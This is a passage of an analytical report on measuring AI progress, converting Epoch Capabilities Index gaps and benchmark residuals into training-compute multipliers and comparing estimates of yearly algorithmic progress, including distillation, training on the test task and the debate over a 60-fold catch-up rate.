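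The second example is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a gap of 2.65 − 1.60 = 1.05 units. This gives a factor of e^6.25, or about 500, though the Llama 2 slope would make it 190 and the Llama 3.1 slope 6,300. OpenAI would have needed about 500 times GPT-4's training compute to reach GPT-5's score with GPT-4's recipe, if that recipe responded to compute as Meta's did and if the line stays straight far beyond the largest Llama model. The factor is not an estimate of the compute OpenAI actually used for GPT-5.

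### ECI points per order of magnitude

The two anchor models can be used to convert k to the scale of the public index. They are 0.84 units apart in the paper (2.65 − 1.81) and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 points. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units at the mean slope, or about 9 ECI points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which by this conversion is about one and a half orders of magnitude of effective compute a year.

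The conversion is approximate because the paper's 2.65 is for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, which may not be the version behind the public anchor, and because Epoch AI has since added data and changed the fitting method. The current ECI scores of the Llama models allow a rough check. The models' training compute is estimated with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, using the amounts of text that Meta reported. The last column of the table gives the slope of a straight line through each family's scores.

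| Family | k | Units per tenfold compute | ECI points per tenfold compute, converted from k | ECI points per tenfold compute, from current scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 10 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 11 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 7 | 8 |
| Mean | 0.168 | 0.39 | 9 | 11 |

The families rank in the same order on the current index, but all three slopes are steeper. Because the slope is in an exponent, the difference between 9 and 11 points has a large effect on the compute estimate. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to a factor of about 150 in compute with the converted slope and about 65 with the current one. Converting ECI points into compute therefore requires measuring k and the gap on the same version of the index. The individual scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 89 to 105 for the smallest Llama 2 model.

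### Compute in units of a reference family

Ruan and colleagues expressed capability as an amount of compute a year and a half before the Rosetta Stone paper, using a different method. They started with principal component analysis, which replaces a table of scores with a few weighted sums. It chooses the weights of the first sum to account for as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later sum does the same for the variation that remains.

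Three such components explain about 97% of the variation across the benchmarks. The first, the general factor, explains nearly 80% by itself and is close to a weighted average of all the scores. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming. Within a model family, all three components generally rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the line differs from family to family.

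To predict a particular task, they combine the three components into one number, P, with weights fitted to that task. They then draw the line that relates P to compute for a reference family, for which they chose Llama 2:

P = w × ln(compute) + b

Solving for compute gives ln(compute) = (P − b) / w. The result is the amount of training compute a Llama 2 model would need to perform as well as the model being evaluated. For example, if w were 0.5 and b were −26 for some task, a model with a P of 1 would match a Llama 2 model trained with e^54, or about 2.8 × 10²³, operations. That is a little over three times the compute Meta used to train the smallest Llama 2 model. The calculation needs only the model's benchmark scores, so it also works for closed models such as GPT-4, whose developers have not disclosed their compute.

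The algebra is the same as in the Rosetta Stone paper, with w in place of k. However, Ruan and colleagues take both the slope and the starting level from a single family, which gives an absolute number of operations. The Rosetta Stone paper averages the slope over three families and gets only a ratio between two models. The weights in P also change with the task, whereas the ECI gives each model a single score. A model trained mainly on code can therefore have a higher Llama 2 compute equivalent on a programming task than on a language task.

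Predictions made this way have held up fairly well. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and found that September that the curves still accurately predicted the scores of 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. They also used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's performance on two benchmarks for AI agents. But the method is seriously limited for studying several generations of models, because it needs scores for nearly every model on every benchmark. Less than 1% of the scores in their table were missing, compared with about 80% in the Rosetta Stone data. The components are also weighted sums of benchmark scores, so they level off when those scores do.

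It is less clear what the first component measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a proxy for model size, and that the factor models psychologists use for human test scores have the same problem when applied to language models. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. When fitted to public leaderboard results, this model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

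This criticism is important for anyone who wants to know whether a model can reason. It is less serious for a conversion into compute, which needs a measure that rises steadily with scale. But compute depends on the amount of training data as well as model size, so a measure that mostly tracked the number of parameters would underestimate the compute used to train small models on a great deal of text.

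### What a single number leaves out

The most common objection to the ECI is that models have different strengths, which one score cannot show. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges this and gives examples. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

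Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns across the data behind the index. The first principal component gives positive weight to all the main benchmarks and accounts for about half the variation. The second is only just distinguishable from noise, but it is easy to interpret. Models that score high on it tend to be strong at agentic tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude.

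Half is much less than the nearly 80% Ruan and colleagues found. Their models ranged from very small to large, and when models differ that much in scale, almost any test ranks them in the same order. The later analysis used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and had to fill in many missing scores. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. The median rank correlation between its benchmarks is 0.73, which is high, but a benchmark with results from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 will correlate with nearly any other benchmark that covers the same years. One number therefore describes progress across generations better than differences between rival models released in the same month.

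The Rosetta Stone paper defends its single capability score mainly by arguing that it predicts well enough. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the capability score explains 81% of the variation in benchmark scores on average. It also tracks a measure that was not used in the fit, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, which is based on how long humans take to do the tasks a model can complete. In a test on models held out from the fit, the capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

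Epoch AI has also started to publish separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The method, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. At 9 points per order of magnitude, that 5-point difference corresponds to a factor of about 3.5 in compute. The scores help compare models, but Epoch AI warns against using them to assess long-term trends in a domain.

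Developers may also tune their models for well-known tests. The Rosetta Stone paper estimated capabilities separately from recent benchmarks that leading developers report and from recent ones they do not, and the first estimates were 0.12 units higher on average. That difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, it would double a model's compute equivalent. The choice of benchmarks matters less for the overall trend. Across 100 runs that each dropped some benchmarks at random, the median growth of the frontier was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

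Specialisation raises a harder problem for compute equivalents. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for why scores rise together. Models may have a single deep ability, so that whatever improves it helps with every task, or developers may work on many unrelated skills at once because customers want all of them. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second explanation. If a new model is good at software tasks because its developer made special training data for them, using more compute with an old training recipe might never produce the same mix of skills. The factor of 500 for GPT-5 would then describe a larger GPT-4 with the same overall score but different strengths.

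### Whether equal steps are equal

Another objection is that the size of the capability gap between two models depends on the curve the analyst chose, even though benchmark scores show fairly reliably which model is better. On any one benchmark, the logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 80% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 80% to 94%, because each multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about four. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% would make the first gain more than twice as large as the second.

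The Rosetta Stone paper tried both a straight line and a logistic curve, which explained 86.8% and 86.4% of the variation in scores, respectively. Both fit well, so the data do not show which one gives the right spacing between capability scores. The choice probably has a modest effect for models with many middling scores, because the two curves nearly coincide in that range. It could have a larger effect for the newest models, because few of them have done well on the hardest benchmarks. The paper also says it probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks, which would make a model that did well on them look more capable than it is.

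Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The linear reading is reasonable, but it can't be checked directly because there is no independent measure of how impressive a gain is.

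The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, but neither affects the conversion into compute. The formula, exp(gap / k), uses only gaps between scores, so moving the zero changes nothing. The gap and k are in the same unit, so doubling every number on the scale doubles both and leaves the result unchanged. The conversion requires only that, for a fixed recipe, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points everywhere on the scale, so the scale doesn't have to measure capability in any deeper sense.

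The slope may not hold at higher scores. It is lowest for Llama 3.1, the most capable of the three families, on both the original scale and the current one. Meta's newer recipe may have gained less from scale, or the index may compress differences between models in that range. If the slope keeps falling at higher scores, the mean of 0.168 is too high for recent models and the formula understates their compute equivalents. If the index instead stretches the gaps between the newest models, the formula overstates them. A direct test would need models with the same recipe, known compute and ECI scores between 130 and 160, but the largest Llama 3.1 model scores only 129.

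## Models that score far above or below the compute trend

A model's residual is the gap between its actual score and the score the trend line predicts from its training compute. Residuals should reflect better methods and data, but they also reflect several things that have little to do with progress.

### From residual to compute multiplier

A residual converts into a compute multiplier in the same way as a gap between two models. On the current ECI, where the Llama families gain about 11 points on average from a tenfold increase in compute, it is

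multiplier = 10^(residual / 11)

A model that scores 11 points above the trend line performs like a typical model trained with ten times as much compute, and one that scores 11 points below it performs like a typical model trained with a tenth as much.

Percentage scores are usually converted to log-odds first, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p, because a one-point gain means more near the ceiling. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds on MMLU-Pro, after correcting scores for guessing. With that slope, a model that scores 60% where the curve predicts 50% has a multiplier of about 3, and one that scores 90% where the curve predicts 80% has a multiplier of about 11.

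The result also depends on where the trend line is placed. The table below uses a line with a slope of 11 points that passes through Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in September 2024. The model took 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scores 129, near the middle of the non-reasoning models of its time. The compute figures and scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Training compute | ECI score | Residual | Multiplier |
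|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | +20 | 70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133 | +10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 | +8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | −8 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 | −8 | 0.19 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 | −8 | 0.17 |

Large multipliers are much less certain than small ones. Lowering the slope from 11 points to 9 raises DeepSeek-V3's multiplier only from 5 to 6, but raises Kimi K2.5's from 70 to about 170.

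### Above the line: curated data and distillation

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known small models with high scores. Microsoft trained them on carefully selected text and on synthetic text written by other language models. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) lists Phi-4 among the recent models that outperform older ones trained with the same compute on two hard benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers do.

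The usual compute figure for Phi-4 leaves out the compute used to generate its synthetic data, much of which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining Phi-4. Adding that would change the model's residual by only about one ECI point. The larger omission is the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1, which it assumes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with little extra compute, is 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

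Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. A developer estimating how much of its own compute it needs to catch up can leave out the teacher's. But leaving it out of an estimate of the total compute needed to produce a capability makes the student look far more efficient than it is.

The same problem arises with distillation, in which a student model is trained to imitate a stronger teacher. In the strict version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. In a looser version, it trains on text the teacher generated. Either way, standard estimates count only the compute used to train the student and omit the compute used to train and run the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

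Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick, a more recent case, from a much larger model called Behemoth. Maverick matches DeepSeek-V3 on the ECI with two thirds of the compute, but Maverick's multiplier of 8 excludes Behemoth's compute.

For Kimi K2.5, the role of distillation is disputed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling from Claude's outputs, along with DeepSeek and MiniMax. The same article tries to work out how much distillation can achieve. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the students matched ordinary models that had used several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude more on MATH. The scores also held up very differently as the students got smaller:

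| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Judged by MATH alone, the 7-billion-parameter student appears to have lost almost nothing. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of tasks by a factor of several, probably less than ten. If so, distillation alone can't explain a multiplier of 70.

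Much of the rest seems to come from post-training. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146, 13 points more than DeepSeek-V3, but it took only 27% more compute, enough for about one point at the usual slope. The March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 gained four points with no change in its estimated compute. Most of these gains probably came from post-training, including the training that taught V3.2 to reason at length.

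In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that pruned and distilled models usually have a lower capability density than the originals. Capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model, divided by the number that model has. The finding only appears to conflict with the idea that distillation makes models efficient, because density is relative to parameter count, while the multipliers in the table are relative to training compute. A distilled model can lose more capability than its smaller size would justify and still take very little compute to train.

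Judging models by parameter count also overstates the progress made by small models trained on a great deal of text. Llama 3.1 8B has about a ninth of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and scores slightly higher on the ECI, 116 against 113. But Meta used about 50% more compute to train the smaller model, and at the usual slope this accounts for most of the difference in score.

### Below the line: old recipes and very large models

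GPT-4's negative residual mostly reflects its age. It was the most capable model available when OpenAI released it, and it falls below the trend line only because the line runs through a model released 18 months later. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points higher than GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute. A single residual can also be noisy. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 has the same estimated training compute as the March version but scores 122 instead of 126, a difference equivalent to a factor of more than two in compute.

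Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4 and has almost the same multiplier. On this measure, Meta surpassed GPT-4 through more compute rather than more efficient use of it. Two months later, Qwen2.5-72B matched the 405B model with about a fifth of the compute. By December 2024, Meta's own Llama 3.3 70B was within two points of the 405B model, with less than a fifth of its compute. In April, Llama 3 70B had scored five points lower than Llama 3.3 70B, despite using slightly more compute. Better post-training probably explains most of that improvement, so Meta's post-training at the time may also have held back the 405B model.

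Grok 3 used about nine times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B and falls about as far below the trend line. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests three reasons. xAI, Grok 3's developer, probably had somewhat weaker algorithms than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Grok 3 also seems too small for the compute used to train it. It generates text about twice as fast as GPT-4.5, which suggests it has less than half as many active parameters. A smaller model takes less compute to run and to train further with reinforcement learning, but it gains less from pretraining. Finally, public estimates of Grok 3's training compute may be too high.

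An error in the compute estimate probably doesn't fully explain why Grok 3 scores below the trend. Grok 3 would fall on the trend line only if its true compute were about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixth of the current estimate. GPT-4.5, which has a similar compute estimate, scores slightly lower than Grok 3. In 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 3 and its successor, Grok 4, as probably inefficient for their size.

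### Training on the test task

A model can also score above the trend because its training resembled the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, distinguish this from cheating, where the actual test questions end up in the training data. Developers commonly and legitimately add question-and-answer material to pretraining, or choose the data mix that raises benchmark scores.

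"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its regression assumes that accuracy stays at the level of guessing up to some amount of compute, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Another term measures the average advantage of models trained after November 2023, when developers began to describe training practices that may prepare models for benchmark tasks in their technical reports. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

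A score a few points above the compute trend can represent a large efficiency gain. Denain found that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so scoring 7 points above the trend would be equivalent to using nearly 4 times as much compute.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The fine-tuning took very little compute compared with pretraining. The older models improved a great deal, much more than the newer ones. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark.

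Two further experiments make it less likely that the fine-tuning just suited older models better. In the first, the researchers took only older models, fine-tuned one copy of each on the task data and left another unchanged. The fine-tuned copies gained an advantage much like that of the newer models, and it disappeared when both sets of copies received further fine-tuning.

The second experiment changed the format of the questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, the standard method checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage with this method, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when the researchers used the first method. Leaked answers would not explain this pattern well.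 The newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more.

The adjustment also changed comparisons between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little task material, did no better than guessing on the original tests. After fine-tuning, all three families followed similar trends. The best accuracy at each level of compute had improved since November 2023, but after fine-tuning that improvement was about a sixth as large.

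The newer models may still have made real progress. If a small amount of the right data raises a test score as much as several times more compute would, training has become more efficient for that test, although the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Many of the newer models were also small and trained on far more text than is optimal for their compute, which should have made their scores slightly lower at equal compute. Yet Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after the adjustment, with similar pretraining compute, so some improvement in pretraining may have made up for that handicap.

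A high score on one familiar benchmark is weak evidence of a better training recipe. The evidence is stronger if the model keeps its advantage when the format changes or when all the models are given equal fine-tuning. The experiments cover only models of up to 70 billion parameters from before the rise of reasoning models, so they don't show how much of Kimi K2.5's residual would remain under either test.

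### Splitting residuals into shared, developer and model effects

Mertens and colleagues ask who benefits from the efficiency that residuals measure. If methods spread quickly, all developers should improve together. If some developers have a "secret sauce", their models should be consistently above the line. The study covers 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fits

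log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the remainder is specific to each model. Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power gives a compute multiplier. For example, the effect for the last period is 0.69, so shared progress since the first period was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

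Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among models from ten major developers. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on which models the analysis includes, and shared progress explains 3% to 10%. In the full sample, 47% of the variation is specific to individual models. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On MATH Level 5 the ratio is 186, perhaps because some developers trained particular models for mathematics.

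The relative contributions of the factors change at the frontier. The table shows how each factor contributed over the period to the improvement in the best model and to the decline in compute of the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
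| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30% to 85%, and compute contributed more than the entire gain. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, the compute needed to score above 15% fell by a factor of 50, with shared progress and developer-specific methods contributing about equally to offsetting this reduction.

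The frontier result is believable in direction but doubtful in size. The paper puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 operations, about ten times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would contribute about 2.1 instead of 2.9. The slope may also be too steep for large models. Among the 61 models from major developers with above-median compute, a tenfold increase added only 0.47 to the log-odds, which would reduce the contribution to about 1.7. Compute would still be the largest factor either way, but shared progress and developer methods would account for more of the result.

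The developer effects are also least certain for the developers people most want to know about. OpenAI's estimate corresponds to a multiplier of about 10 relative to small developers, but its standard error is almost as large as the effect, so the data are compatible with no advantage. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. DeepSeek's multiplier of 2.3 is probably too low, because the paper gives DeepSeek-V3 about 19 times as much compute as Epoch AI does. The paper apparently counts all the parameters in this mixture-of-experts model, not just those each token uses.

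Microsoft and Nvidia have the highest multipliers, both about 60, and both used larger models to build small ones. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a larger model and then distilling it, so the paper's figure of 10^21.4 operations leaves out most of the compute used to produce it. Below the frontier, part of what looks like a developer's proprietary technique is therefore compute already used to train a larger model.

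## Benchmark-based estimates of yearly algorithmic progress

A residual measures how far one model lies from a trend line. If residuals rise over time, developers are getting more capability from the same compute, and the speed of the rise gives a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Published benchmark-based estimates of this rate range from about 3× to about 60× per year. Much of that spread exists because analysts use one name for several quantities.

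### From a rise in b to a yearly rate

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts from its straight line between capability and the logarithm of compute, with the slope k taken from Meta's Llama families. Once k is fixed, a model's capability score and training compute determine its b, the quality of its training recipe:

b = capability − k × ln(compute)

The paper calculates b for models that set a capability record on release, leaving out distilled ones, and fits a straight line to b over time. The yearly rise converts into a compute multiplier in the same way as a gap between two models:

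yearly rate = exp(yearly rise in b / k)

The rise was 0.297 units a year, and the mean slope was 0.168. Dividing the rise by the slope gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

By the same figures, capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, of which better methods and data account for 0.30. The other 0.25 units correspond to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the models that use the most compute.

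*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method with how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Any such remainder also includes any error in the measured inputs, such as post-training compute that the estimates leave out. The paper also objects to the fixed slope, because new methods have tended to help large training runs more than small ones. The Rosetta Stone data contain too few frontier models at very different scales to test this.

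The largest known uncertainty is the value of k. The table shows the results with each Llama family's own slope. The last two columns give the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. The 95% confidence intervals in parentheses cover only the uncertainty in the trend of b.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly factor, most capable models | Yearly factor, most efficient models |
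|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 5 (2–10) | 8 (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 4 (1–10) | 4 (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 20 (7–50) | 30 (20–40) |

The most efficient models are those with the highest b at the time of their release, whether or not they set a capability record. With the mean slope, algorithmic progress among these models is about 9× per year.

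A lower slope raises the estimate because less of the improvement is explained by additional compute, so b rises faster, and because each unit of b corresponds to more compute. With the frontier figures above, the formula becomes exp(0.55 / k) / 4.5, which gives 3.5 for a slope of 0.20 and 22 for a slope of 0.12. This accounts for nearly all of the difference between the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 rows. Each of those slopes comes from only four models.

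Other ways of estimating the slope give answers that differ just as much. The slope fitted to all models together, 0.22, gives a rate of 2.7 for the most capable models (interval 1.1 to 6.5). A regression that estimates the slope and the yearly rise together gives 20 (interval 7 to 40), but the two are hard to separate because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods.

A single rate can also hide changes over time. The best-fitting break in the paper's frontier trend is in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, the mean slope gives rates of about 2 before the break and 13 after. The break may be partly noise, because the same test found an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none. But reasoning models set all the records in the data after October 2024, so a real acceleration is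 plausible, even if it began somewhat later than April.

These figures also stop in late 2025. AP (2026), citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly in autumn 2026 as a year earlier. METR's analysis is hard to convert into a compute multiplier because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

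### Three quantities with one name

"Algorithmic progress" can mean a rise in the efficiency of the most capable models, a rise in the efficiency of the most efficient models, or catch-up, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. A small invented dataset shows how much these can differ. It assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to any model's score. The last column, which serves as b, gives the score each recipe would reach at 10²⁴ operations.

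| Model | Released | Training compute | Score | Score adjusted to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 10²⁵ | 120 | 110 |
| B | January 2024 | 10²⁴ | 113 | 113 |
| C | January 2025 | 10²⁶ | 135 | 115 |
| D | January 2025 | 10²⁴ | 120 | 120 |

The most capable model was A in 2024 and C in 2025. Their adjusted scores differ by 5 points, and 10^(5/10) is about 3, so the efficiency of the most capable models roughly tripled. The most efficient model was B in 2024 and D in 2025. Their adjusted scores differ by 7 points, so the efficiency of the most efficient models rose by a factor of about 5. The catch-up estimate is a factor of 10, because the least compute that had produced a score of 120 fell from 10²⁵ operations in 2024 to 10²⁴ in 2025.

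Catch-up is fastest in this example because A used its compute poorly. A larger version of B could have scored 120 in 2024 with half of A's compute. Only the remaining factor of 5 reflects an improvement in the best recipe.

An analyst can measure catch-up without knowing the slope. If a tenfold increase in compute added 8 points instead of 10, the other two rates would both be 7.5, but catch-up would still be 10. However, catch-up is less informative about the frontier. Distillation, for instance, lets a developer match an existing model with less compute, but as Epoch AI notes, it doesn't let a developer that already trains the largest models reach higher capabilities with the same budget.

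The data of Mertens and colleagues show similar differences between real models. Using regression, they estimated shared progress at 7.5-fold between two periods whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, or 3.5-fold a year. Over roughly the same time, the compute that major developers needed to score above 15% fell 50-fold, or around 10-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold.

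The 3.5 estimate is an average over a period of uneven progress. The effect for the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, was already as large as that for the last period, so the regression shows no shared progress between the two periods. This seems to contradict the acceleration in the Rosetta Stone data. A likely reason is that Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models.

### The estimate of 60 times a year

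The best-known high estimate is of the catch-up rate, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scher (2025) combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher set thresholds on the index every 5 points from 5 to 65. For each threshold, Scher picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of the line gives the catch-up rate for that threshold.

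Twelve thresholds had enough models to fit a line, and their median rate is 16 times a year. The figure of 60 is a rounded weighted average of nine of these rates, with weights Scher chose by judgement. Six of the nine rates are between 9 and 26, and the other three are 70, 210 and 30,000.

Without the 45-point threshold, which has a rate of 30,000, the average falls from 57 to about 25 with the same weights. The line for this threshold covers less than seven months, starting with Grok 3 in February 2025. Scher acknowledges the problem with such short lines, noting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the threshold about a week after Grok 3 with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, even though training had not become ten times as efficient in that week.

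Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, replied that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people in the field believe that their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, the two models resemble model A in the invented data. Both score so far below the ECI's compute trend that a typical late-2024 model could match either with less than a fifth of the compute, without any progress in methods. Shah suggested giving one rate for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

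Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah accepted that the original objection was wrong, but thought the average had fallen a lot for the removal of two models and preferred the median. Shah still expected the method to overstate catch-up, because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models for benchmarks, and because reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to answering. Even so, Shah agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

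Removing Grok 3 doesn't fix the estimate at the 45-point threshold, where the rate is still above 3,000. The 10-point line also depends on only three models, and leaving out one of them can lower the rate from 70 to 1.2 or raise it to 10 million. Four of the lines start with GPT-4, which scores 21.5, because the dataset has no earlier model with both a score and a compute estimate. A much smaller model could probably have passed 5 points in early 2023, so the 5-point line starts too high.

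A comparison between two models from the same developer avoids some of these problems. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher with about an eleventh of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 46-fold per year. However, it is a reasoning model and generated about seven times as many tokens on the index's questions, which made it more expensive to run at similar prices per token. Reasoning can't explain the whole gain, because Scher found that the two base models were also very close in capability.

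The Rosetta Stone paper had already tried almost the same method on its own capability scale. It found rates of 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and used them only as a check on its main result. Its example of what can go wrong is GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year's progress would be a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Scher replies that the paper's main method has the worse data problem, since it estimates its slope from only 12 models.

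Both methods have too little data, but the median of 16 summarizes Scher's results much better than the average of 57. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Scher and Shah also made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 66 in September 2025 with 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction.

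Policy papers have since quoted Scher's figure alongside estimates of other quantities. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a single range of 3 to 60 times a year. The low end comes from pretraining loss and the high end from catch-up on benchmarks, so the range is wide mostly because researchers measured different things.

### Parameters and prices

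The Densing Law of Xiao and colleagues gives a similar rate for another quantity, capability density, which measures capability relative to parameter count. They calculated it for 29 open base models on five benchmarks, and the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, growing about 12-fold a year. For instance, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters.

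A 12-fold rise in density may save no training compute, because a model with a twelfth of the parameters and twelve times as many training tokens uses the same amount of compute. Xiao and colleagues compare every model with reference models trained on one trillion tokens, so when a small model is trained on far more text, part of its higher density comes from that extra training. The reference models they trained also had fewer than a billion parameters, so they had to extrapolate to compare them with large models.

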